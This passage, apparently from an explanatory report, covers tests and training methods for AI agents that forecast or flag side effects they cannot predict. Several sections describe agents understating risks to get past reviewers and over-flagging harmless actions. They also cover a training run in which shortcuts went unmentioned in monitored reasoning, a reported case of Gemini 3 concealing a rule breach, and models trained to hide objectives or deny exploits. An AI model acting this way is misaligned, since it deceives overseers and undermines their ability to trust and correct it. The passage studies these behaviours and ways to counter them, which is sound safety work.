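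Asking about two installations avoids this problem. For the converter with the announced rate, the probability that installations on two separate computers *both* contact a server is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. For the other converter, it is 30%, because the two installations always behave alike. A Brier score on this second question rewards an agent for distinguishing the two converters. The evaluator only has to install each program twice.

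Evaluators can also look at how far a new piece of evidence moves the forecast. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with coins. After one head in two tosses, or twenty in forty, an ideal observer who starts with no preference gives a 50% chance of heads. One more head raises that chance to 60% after the two tosses, but only to about 51% after the forty. The paper defines the weight of a belief as the number of new observations it is worth, and reports the weight of beliefs in nine open models.

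The models were given 64 tosses. They weighted these as if they were between 20 and 53 observations when the tosses were listed one by one, depending on the model and the question, and between 9 and 151 when the same tosses were summarised as counts. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new ones, which brought the weight to between 58 and 67 in either format. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were also near 64.

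This suggests that an agent should write its evidence next to the probability, for example "30%, based on similar programs; I know nothing about this one". But installers are much more complicated than coins, and nobody can count the observations behind a general impression of free PDF software.

### Cases that look identical to the agent

An evaluator can design a test so that "I can't predict this" is the correct answer. The evaluator writes two versions of an installer with the same name, web page, documentation and file size, but only one contacts a server. The agent can read everything except the code, and it has no sandbox to run the installer in. As with the two `npm run build` projects, no forecast based on the visible information can be right about both versions, so the agent should say it can't predict whether the installer will contact a server.

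No published benchmark seems to test side effects in this way, so the method below is a proposal. *SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) presents the benchmark with the most similar method, which tests models on invented languages. In one item, the model starts with 256 possible languages. A stated rule eliminates half of them, and three dictionary entries narrow the rest to 16. In all 16, "helu" means fox, so the model should answer a question about that word. But eight of them have one word order and eight have another, so the model should abstain from a question about word order. Half of all questions have an answer, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores 50%.

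Most of the models did badly. Eight setups with models of up to 32 billion parameters had to answer without visible reasoning. The four that followed the answer format reliably gave an answer about equally often whether or not the evidence settled the question. A model with 235 billion parameters scored 67.1% when it could reason visibly, but it got all eight questions right in only 11 of 192 groups.

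A test for agents could use the same design. For each pair of installers, the evaluator would also ask about an effect that both versions share and that the documentation describes, such as a new file in the Downloads folder. There the agent should give a forecast. A further pair could include a readable settings file that shows whether the program uses the network, so that an agent which checks the file can answer. The score would be

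share of unpredictable effects flagged − share of predictable effects flagged.

An agent that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A perfect agent scores 1.

Wu and colleagues built similar paired tasks for coding agents, but they scored whether a system blocked the command. The dangerous and harmless versions of each task also differ in code that an agent can often open and read, so "I can't predict this" isn't always the right answer. In one comparison, the approving model saw the full conversation instead of only the command, but the added text didn't distinguish the two versions. Harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, while wrongly blocked harmless tasks rose from 52.0% to 61.8%, so the model mostly became more cautious. A score that subtracts points for unnecessary flags would make that visible.

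Such a test is hard to build because unintended clues can reveal the answer. Xu and Guan had to discard two earlier designs. In the first, a simple rule that ignored the content of the evidence reached 93.05% accuracy, and in the second, the number of remaining languages revealed the answer. With installers, the clue might be a file's date, or the fact that only the unpredictable programs have unfamiliar names. The evaluator should confirm that everything the agent received was identical for the two versions, and should use invented names in the predictable cases too.

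If the agent also gives probabilities, the share of harmful versions affects which forecast scores best. When one installer in each pair is harmful, the best possible forecast is 50%, which would be far too high for ordinary software. The evaluator could use one harmful version for every 30 harmless ones, or score only the flags.

In the tests so far, the evaluator names the effect, so the agent doesn't have to think of it. In a more realistic test, the evaluator would ask only, "What will this installer change, and what can't you predict?" The agent's flag would count if it covered the difference between the two versions and was too narrow to fit the predictable cases as well. An agent that writes "I can't tell whether it contacts other computers" would pass. An agent that never thinks of the network would fail, even if it could answer correctly when asked about the network directly.

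## Training agents to notice where their forecasts end

Even an honest agent can't warn anyone about the network if it never thinks of it. Such blind spots seem to be common. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. Training might help, because developers can ask an agent what it expects, run the action somewhere safe, and reward the agent for how well its statement matches what happened.

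### A training loop

Nobody seems to have published a training run that rewards an agent for flagging side effects it cannot predict. The training loop below is a proposal, though most of its parts already exist.

1. The agent receives a task on a fresh copy of a machine and proposes a command, such as one that installs a converter.
2. Before the command runs, the agent writes an effect forecast and flags. The training software collects several such statements about the same command.
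3. The command runs in a sandbox that records which files it changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts.
4. The software compares this record with each statement and counts the flags, the wrong forecasts and the missed effects.
5. The resulting score is the reward. The software adjusts the model so that statements scoring above the group's average become more likely.

The last step is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Suppose the penalties are again 1 point for a flag and 20 for a missed effect, and the agent has written three statements about a converter.

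| Statement | Reward if the converter connects to a server | Compared with the average | Reward if it doesn't | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the network | −20 | −11 | 0 | +2.3 |
| Flags the network | −1 | +8 | −1 | +1.3 |
| Flags all six classes of effect | −6 | +3 | −6 | −3.7 |

When the converter connects, training also encourages the statement that flags everything, because that statement did better than saying nothing. Training discourages it only when the converter is harmless, so a training set of mostly dangerous programs would teach over-flagging.

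The agent has to settle on the command before it writes the statement. Otherwise, it could raise its score by choosing commands whose effects are easy to predict. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) saw something like this in *ECHO*, when they trained agents both to solve tasks in a terminal and to predict the terminal's output. When they gave prediction too much weight, some agents ended up running commands with predictable but useless output. Settling on the command first also saves time, because the results of one sandbox run can be used to grade every statement about it.

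This training has to happen away from live systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, treats this as a strict requirement because a learning agent tries actions nobody anticipated and could repeat an irreversible one thousands of times overnight.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards an agent when its prediction of the next state is close in meaning to what it then observes. Combining this with a reward for task success raised the success rate in ALFWorld, a household text game, by 6.9 percentage points compared with rewarding success alone. The method has no separate reward for saying that something can't be predicted. DyMo, a system described in the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), comes closer to this. It learns to predict the results of tool calls and can refuse when its output seems unreliable, but the user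 can't learn from a refusal which effect is uncertain.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara ran a detailed test of whether agents can learn to forecast how their own tasks will end. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a model with 7 billion parameters worked in ALFWorld, in another text game called TextWorld, and in a simulated online shop called WebShop. At each step, the model wrote an action and its confidence that the whole attempt would eventually succeed. The final result, Y, was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it served as the label for every step of that attempt. A step with stated confidence c earned

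r = w₁[1 − (c − Y)²] + w₂ × 4c(1 − c) + 0.2e.

The first term is the Brier score turned into a reward. The second is largest when c is 50% and is meant to keep the model from always answering 0% or 100%. The value of e is 1 if the model writes its confidence in the right format and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ differed between experiments.

The first experiments used recorded attempts, and the model also earned points for choosing the recorded action. Hathidara measured the results with AUROC, which here is the chance that the model stated higher confidence for a step from a successful attempt than for a step from a failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

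| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Confidence after training, with the influence of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The gains are large, but a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the output does better in both text games. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so the step number alone is a clue to the result. The last row shows that the model learned something beyond this clue, since the same adjustment leaves the untrained model between 0.479 and 0.534. The WebShop figures are less certain because they rest on only about 20 successful steps.

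Hathidara then trained the model on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Before training, the model's average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. After training, its average confidence was between 8% and 16%, depending on the reward version. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning how rare success is, which is enough by itself to lower calibration error.

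There is better evidence that the model learned to tell cases apart. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the model solved about as many tasks as before. It mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not clearly improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A similar agent might learn that obscure free converters often cause trouble, which would be enough for a useful flag even if the agent got no better at predicting what this particular one will do.

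The second term of the reward would be a problem for rare side effects. In the live experiments, w₁ was 1 and w₂ was 0.1 in the basic version. If an agent believes the chance of success is p, its expected reward is then highest when it reports

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4.

An agent that believed the chance was 5% would do best by reporting 18%. The average confidence after training with this version was 16%, so the term may well have had this effect. Applied to side effects, the term would lead an agent to report a 1% risk as 15% and no risk as 14%.

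Hathidara also tried six forms of the calibration reward on WebShop. The resulting models had AUROCs from 0.820 to 0.882, with no clear differences between them, while a model rewarded only for the task scored 0.559. Hathidara classes only three of the six forms as proper scoring rules. AUROC depends only on how the probabilities rank, so it can't show whether the other three forms made them too high or too low.

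### Why success is a poor substitute for side effects

If a file converter works perfectly but also sends copies of the documents abroad, an agent rewarded only for finishing its tasks would become more confident about using it, because each attempt would count as a success.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a run labelled successful can include changes the user didn't authorise. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets, and compared the changes each model made with a list of those the user had authorised. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs. Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests. Without those requests, 4.1% of successful runs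 included one. These figures don't directly measure side effects that agents failed to predict, because an agent can predict a change that nobody authorised, for example when it forwards the wrong e-mail.

Training for success doesn't seem to teach agents much about the effects of their actions either. When Shrivastava and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model only for success, the share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 35% to 60%, but its predictions of what the terminal would print barely improved. When the training also included prediction, the model's prediction error on those tasks fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Prediction training can also use failed attempts, because those produce terminal output too.

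Terminal output doesn't show all of an action's effects. An installer may print "Installation complete" without listing the servers it contacted, so the training loop needs the sandbox's own record of files, programs and connections.

### Tools that make agents overconfident

An agent may look for more information before writing its forecast, but some ways of doing so make it overconfident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model either web search for factual questions or a code interpreter for mathematics, then compared its average confidence with and without the tool on questions it got wrong.

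| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code interpreter, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code interpreter, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a search usually returns something, however irrelevant, while faulty code often produces an error message.

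A trial run of the converter looks more like using the code interpreter, but side effects rarely produce error messages. A converter that copies documents abroad and then closes normally looks the same to the agent as a harmless one. So a sandbox can correct overconfidence about side effects only if the agent can see what changed.

Xuan and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence through training. They first gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss. On Natural Questions, this cut the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under this reward, a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0 points, the same as a correct answer with 0% confidence, so training can produce a model that answers incorrectly and reports 0% confidence.

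Their new reward, for stated confidence q, was

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer;
- −β₂q² for a wrong one.

Every correct answer now earns at least 1 point, and no wrong answer earns more than 0. Accuracy was 45.5%, slightly higher than without the calibration reward, and calibration error was 0.303. The improvement in calibration carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

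If this reward were adapted to side effects by replacing "correct answer" with "finished task", an agent that silently installed the document-copying converter would always outscore one that stopped and flagged the risk. Scoring the agent's statement about side effects separately from the task would be safer, and the proposed loop makes this possible by settling the command first.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

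Learning theorists studied a similar problem long before today's agents. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that receives one case after another. For each case, it must either predict the outcome or answer "I don't know", and if it chooses the second, it then observes the outcome. The learner has to meet two requirements:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, *every* prediction it makes is within ε of the truth.
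2. The number of times it answers "I don't know" stays below a limit B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The first requirement rules out a learner that guesses, and the second rules out one that always declines to predict. Both must hold even if an opponent chooses the cases.

A learner can notice where its forecasts end by keeping a list of every explanation that fits the evidence so far. If all the explanations give the same prediction for the next case, the learner makes that prediction. If they differ, it answers "I don't know", and the outcome then rules out at least one of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so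 the learner answers "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

The guarantee depends on the true explanation being on the list. If a football match on television can also start a fight, but no explanation on the list includes that, all the remaining explanations might agree and be wrong. Similarly, an installer can always do something nobody listed. This is the unawareness described at the start, which Li and colleagues leave as an open problem.

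The guarantee can also require a lot of data. To learn the probability that a biased coin comes up heads, the method needs (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses. Getting within one percentage point with 95% certainty takes about 18,400 tosses, and the learner outputs "I don't know" before each one.

Some harms occur only when several conditions hold at once. If there are n possible conditions and a learner doesn't know which of them matter, it may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times to avoid ever being wrong, or about a million times for 40 conditions. With 40 conditions, a learner that guesses "no harm" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but each is a missed harm. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study learners that are allowed some mistakes so that they can say "I don't know" less often.

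A language model trained with the proposed loop would have no such guarantee. The learner in the theory also observes the outcome each time it outputs "I don't know", but outside the sandbox, a user who reads a flag may cancel the action, and then nobody finds out whether the flag was justified. Developers who continued training on real use would mostly have outcomes for the actions that users allowed.

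### Unfamiliar tools

Training on one set of tools can make an agent's behaviour worse on another. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned, among other things, to ask for confirmation before irreversible actions with office tools. On 498 tasks with those tools, its unconfirmed irreversible actions fell from 94 to none. In an online shop whose tools it had never used, they rose from 7 in 547 tasks before training to between 24 and 37 afterwards. The trained models also completed more of the shop tasks, so someone checking only their success rate would have missed the problem.

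The training had not shown the model which tools were destructive, and the model seems to have linked asking for confirmation to the tools' names. Adding the effects to the descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office examples reduced the number only from 24 to 19. Asking for confirmation is also easier than flagging effects the agent cannot predict, because the agent only has to recognise that a purchase is irreversible. The agent would need practice with many kinds of tools under many names, and the evaluator should test it on families of tools left out of the training.

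The model also failed every task that required asking which of two people with the same first name the user meant, and it had never been rewarded for asking during training. An agent trained to flag network connections may likewise remain poor at flagging uncertainty about who will receive an e-mail.

### Rare harms and missing labels

Shrivastava and colleagues used 8,770 tasks across all subjects. If one converter in 1,000 copies documents, a training set of that many converters would include only about nine that do. The developer could add harmful programs until they make up half of the set, but this would make the agent's probabilities too high.

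Ordinary software can correct this by adjusting the odds. Suppose the agent reports a 90% chance of harm, which is odds of 9 to 1. In training, the odds that a program was harmful were 1 to 1, but in reality they are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 9 to 999, or about 0.9%. This works only if the added programs resemble the harmful ones that people encounter.

High overall accuracy doesn't show that training has worked. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that predicted whether actions would break safety rules. The models did worse when predicting further ahead. They could also be fairly accurate overall and still miss many of the risky cases, because most actions were harmless. Developers should therefore track the share of harmful effects that the agent forecasts or flags.

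Sandbox trials can also train an agent to make false forecasts. If a file converter waits a week before it copies any documents to another computer, a one-hour trial records no connection. The scoring software then gives full marks for the forecast "this program will not contact other computers" and deducts a point if the agent says it cannot predict this. More training would make the agent more confident in the false forecast. The software should score only effects that the sandbox could have revealed and treat the rest as unlabelled. A developer could catch some delayed effects by moving the sandbox's clock forward, but not effects that a program withholds when it detects the sandbox.

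Human reactions are harder still, because a sandbox contains no people. The agent might instead have to learn from written examples when to flag that it cannot predict how people will react. This could work reasonably well, since *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that agents learned from examples of good behaviour and that penalising bad actions added nothing.

Even correct labels for single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents sandbox-verified predictions for the next action, the agents still broke safety rules later in the task. The private key in the earlier example does no harm in the project folder until the agent publishes it, perhaps ten steps later. The sandbox would have to run the whole task to show the leak, and the software would have to trace the leak back to the step where the agent could have flagged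 it.

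## Why an agent might understate what it does not know, and what counters it

In the training loop described above, the agent is rewarded when its statement matches what happens in a sandbox, and nobody acts on the statement. In ordinary use, a reviewer might read that the PDF converter could send documents to another computer and refuse to install it, so the agent can't finish its task. If the agent is rewarded only for finished tasks, it has a reason for strategic underreporting, which means leaving out the warning even though it has the information.

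An agent can learn to understate what it doesn't know without any intent to deceive. Suppose that during training it describes the same converter in several ways. The reviewer often refuses when it writes "I can't tell whether this program sends your documents anywhere", but usually approves when it writes "This program may go online to look for updates". Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a reward more likely, so the second wording gradually replaces the first, even if the model never reasons about the reviewer.

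### What a low number earns

Suppose the agent's information supports a 30% chance that the converter sends documents to another computer. A reviewer blocks any action with a reported risk of 20% or more. Finishing the task earns 1 point, and a blocked task earns nothing. To encourage honesty, the developer replays every action in a sandbox, including the blocked ones, and deducts w times the Brier loss. The agent's expected reward is then

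- −0.21w if it reports 30%;
- 1 − 0.2221w if it reports 19%.

Reporting 19% instead of the true risk increases the agent's penalty by only 0.0121w (0.0121 is the square of the 11-point gap), and it gains the agent a whole point for finishing. Honest reporting therefore scores higher only if w is above 1/0.0121, or about 83. The required weight depends heavily on how far the true risk is above the reviewer's threshold.

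| True risk | Extra Brier loss from reporting 19% | Weight above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.0004 | 2,500 |
| 25% | 0.0036 | 278 |
| 30% | 0.0121 | 83 |
| 50% | 0.0961 | 10.4 |
| 90% | 0.5041 | 2.0 |

Large lies are easy to deter, but small ones just above the threshold are harder, and no weight deters all of them if the agent can report fractions of a percent.

A large weight also makes training noisy. With w at 83, the agent that reported 19% scores about 5.5 points higher than the honest agent in the 70% of replays where no documents leave, and about 12.8 points lower in the other 30%. In any short stretch of training, the understated figure will usually look better.

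An agent would still understate risks to a reviewer without a sharp threshold. If the chance of a block equals the reported risk, the agent does best by reporting a risk 1/(2w) lower than it believes. With w at 5, it would report a 30% risk as 20%, and with w at 83, as 29.4%. It then understates every risk slightly, which is probably better than understating some a lot, and someone who knew the rewards could correct for it.

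Replaying blocked actions takes computing time, so a developer might score only the actions that ran. This can reward agents for exaggerating risk. An agent that honestly reports a 10% risk has an expected score of 1 − 0.09w, while one that exaggerates the risk to 20% is blocked and scores 0. Exaggerating gives the higher expected score once the weight w is above about 11. At a weight of 83, the agent scores better by getting itself blocked whenever the true risk is above about 1.2%, so a weight chosen to stop understatement produces over-flagging. With these numbers, a weight of 6.3 avoids both understatement and over-flagging, but the developer would have to know the reviewer's threshold and change the weight whenever the threshold changed.

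### Forecasts that influence the decision

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study the general form of this problem in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecast is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a warning of heavy traffic makes drivers choose another road.

A performative forecast, one that affects the outcome it predicts, may have no correct answer. Suppose the agent has to state the probability that documents will leave the computer. If it says 20% or more, the reviewer blocks the converter and the probability is zero. Otherwise, the converter runs and the probability is 30%.

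The remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the action: "*If* the installer runs with the network on, there is a 30% chance that it sends documents to another computer." This stays true whether or not the reviewer allows the installation. In symbols, with F for the forecast, A for the action taken, Y for the outcome, and do(F) meaning that someone issues the forecast F, the requirement is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

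Once the action is fixed, the forecast must have no further effect on the outcome. This could fail if a user reads the warning and still approves the installation, but moves the confidential files to another disk before it begins. The agent can fix this by conditioning its forecast on the location of the files as well as on the action.

A conditional forecast can be correct, but ordinary scoring may not reward the correct one. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option and a decision-maker uses the bets to choose one. Suppose a good result has a 50% chance under option A and a 25% chance under option B, and the decision-maker picks whichever option has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports both figures, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected Brier loss is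 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

This forecaster is not rewarded for completing a task. It misreports only because B's result is easier to predict. An agent scored on how well it forecasts effects might likewise steer a user away from an unfamiliar but probably better program and towards one whose effects it can forecast well.

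Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not work for every way a decision can depend on the forecasts. Sometimes the forecast with the best expected score is wrong even about the option chosen. Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no rule can strictly reward truthful forecasts about the options not taken when the decision-maker simply takes the option that looks best.

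Chen and colleagues proposed one solution in 2011, which is to choose at random some of the time. Suppose the decision-maker takes the better-looking option with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%, and divides each score by the probability of the option taken. In the example, the honest forecaster's expected loss becomes 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, while the liar's becomes 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275 because the decision-maker now sometimes tests the false figure for A. But the decision-maker must occasionally take an option that looks bad. Few users would agree to install one suspicious program in ten to get better forecasts, though a sandbox makes such trials much safer.

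Another approach gives the forecaster the same gains and losses as the decision-maker. A reviewer who blocks at 20% behaves as if the harm were five times as bad as finishing the task is good, since 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for finishing the task and loses 5 whenever documents leak. Getting a 30% risk past the reviewer then earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points on average, while being blocked earns 0, so the agent no longer gains by understating the risk. However, reports of 25% and 90% both lead to a block and earn the same, so the reported figure may be badly wrong. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a proper score fixes this, as long as the score is too small to change which option the forecaster prefers. If a sandbox replays every action, the added score can have any weight, because the agent receives it whatever the reviewer decides. This approach seems to me the most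 natural remedy for agents, but the developer has to decide how bad each harm is and then detect it when it happens.

Their last remedy that bears on the converter is to subtract the loss that even a perfect forecaster would suffer. Estimating that loss takes at least two runs of the same action. An honest forecast of 10% then has an expected loss of zero, so the agent has no reason to get harmless actions blocked. But the agent is still tempted to report 19% instead of 30%, and the weight would again have to be above 83 to prevent this. Accurate scoring can't help much while the agent gets a separate reward for completion and completion depends on the forecast.

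### What models do when disclosure is penalised

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a solution that collects the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Argon itself.

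According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning.

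If shortcuts rose by about the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Open shortcuts fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

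A flag differs from private reasoning because the agent writes it for somebody to act on. The model in Google's run could also have stopped taking shortcuts, whereas an agent can't make a stranger's installer more predictable. But a reviewer who blocks flagged actions penalizes disclosure in a similar way, and I expect a similar result, with agents flagging fewer actions without causing fewer unexpected side effects.

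An agent's private reasoning can help detect understatement if nobody has penalised that reasoning. If the agent writes there that it can't tell where a link leads, and its approval request doesn't mention this, a monitor can compare the two. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* reports a case in which this would have worked. An agent built from an official Kaggle and Google tutorial received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 recognised an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, but it broke the rule, reasoned about concealing this, and left it out of its answer to the user. Nobody had attacked the system or asked the model to hide anything.

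Other evidence suggests that models often don't weigh such consequences at all, so what looks like deliberate concealment may not be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for wrong answers given by several frontier models. The models almost never abstained, even when extreme penalties made frequent abstention the best policy, and their stated confidence didn't change with the penalties either. A model like that is unlikely to work out during a task that a figure of 19% would get past a reviewer. Training could still teach it to write low numbers by reinforcing statements that earned rewards, without the model having to calculate anything.

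### Training models to admit things

Researchers have tried several ways to get models to admit misconduct, mostly after the fact. None of their experiments tests whether an agent will say, before acting, that it can't predict a side effect. Saying so can lead to the agent's task being stopped, which is usually no longer possible when a model admits something afterward.

Joglekar and colleagues introduced OpenAI's confessions method in 2025. As ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes it, the researchers put GPT-5 through ordinary reinforcement learning on various tasks, but in a quarter of the training, the model carried out the task and then reported on its compliance with OpenAI's safety policy, confessing any violations.

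The confession earns a reward only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Joglekar and three colleagues compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. A model that cheated on the task keeps the task reward and earns another for admitting that it cheated. Joglekar and colleagues hypothesise that this will lead to maximally honest confessions.

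OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) calls the method an early proof of concept. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, say it has a low rate of missed misbehaviour, but that it trains the same weights the model uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. A more basic limitation is that a model can confess only what it recognises as a violation, so one that installed the converter without considering the network would have nothing to confess.

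Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a much simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

The researchers tested the trained model on four long tasks that came with a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one, the model had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside e-mail address. In another, it had to book flights only with American Airlines, although these cost far more. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and graded its answers by F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were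 true. The untrained model always denied having one and scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases.

The trained model was less forthcoming about what the objective was. Depending on the task, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, compared with none for the untrained model. When Li and colleagues also gave it an innocent cover story, it revealed fewer details in one of the four tasks. Training also made the model worse at following the developer's instruction when a user's instruction conflicted with it. It did so 61% of the time, down from 72%. The trained model was more honest about its hidden objectives when asked, but it pursued them as successfully as before.

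In the first of two further experiments relevant to training flags, they trained the model only on the admissions and inserted the wrong answers into the conversation as though the model had given them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden objectives in any task. Training an agent on written examples of other agents' flags might therefore improve its honesty less than having it practice writing flags about its own commands.

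In the second, they used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, removed most of the benefit. Training it to say what it believed restored much of the benefit. So if a sandbox reveals an effect that an agent did not suspect at all, the developer should be wary of using that effect as an example of something the agent ought to have admitted. The example could teach the agent to forecast better, but it probably wouldn't teach honesty.

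The hidden objectives in these tests all came from written instructions that the model could reread. Li and colleagues caution that objectives learned in training may behave differently, and that a model may pursue such an objective without being able to describe it. The model revealed more when the researchers asked a multiple-choice question before asking for details, and it refused or denied more often when they began with an open question. An approval form could likewise ask "Is there an effect you cannot predict?" before asking which one.

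Dietz and colleagues separate honest reporting from the task. They train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model works. After the model has answered, the software switches the adapter on, and the model reviews its answer as an "honest persona" and marks it pass or fail. Because the adapter is off during the task and the review is deleted from the conversation, neither can change the model's ordinary behaviour.

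They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. One quirk was a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Half of the test responses exploited a quirk.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean responses passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
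| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, best version | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Faster version, trained on ordinary Llama's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Faster version, trained on the model's own responses | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The most informative comparison is with ordinary Llama, which was given the same responses but hadn't learned the quirks, and which missed more than half of the exploits. The honest persona seems to use information available to the model but not to an outsider, and an understated flag would hide that information. The faster versions, which reuse the model's earlier computations instead of repeating them with the adapter on, were clearly less accurate.

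Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. They also tried two to four wordings of the request for each version and reported the best, so the figures probably make the versions look slightly better than they are. Half the test responses were bad, which makes false alarms a smaller share of all alarms than they would be in practice. If only 1% of responses were bad, about five out of six alarms from the best version would be false.

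A developer could use the same arrangement before an action. The agent would write its command and a forecast of the effects, and the honest persona would then list what the forecast left out. Nobody has tested this. The reviews that Dietz and colleagues collected are about misbehaviour, and not knowing what an installer does isn't misbehaviour.

An agent can be wrong about itself even when it is willing to report what it does not know. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow examples. The models' reports about themselves could differ from their behavior, depending on the subject of those examples. The paper advises against relying on self-reports alone to detect misalignment.

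### Changing what the agent gains

Confessions work by separating the reward for the report from the reward for the task. Separate rewards aren't enough for flags, because a flag comes before the task and can prevent the agent from finishing it. In the example with the 30% risk, the developer scored accuracy and completion separately, and the agent still gained by reporting 19%.

To separate the task reward from the accuracy score properly, the developer has to base the task reward on something the flag can't affect. One way is to finish the task in the sandbox even when the reviewer has blocked it, and to base the reward on that result. The agent then earns its point for completion whatever it reports, so giving the accuracy score any positive weight is enough to favor honest reporting. Another way is to let the task reward adjust only the commands the agent writes, and let the accuracy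 score adjust only its forecasts and flags. But the same model produces both kinds of text, so the pressure to finish tasks might still influence the flags somewhat.

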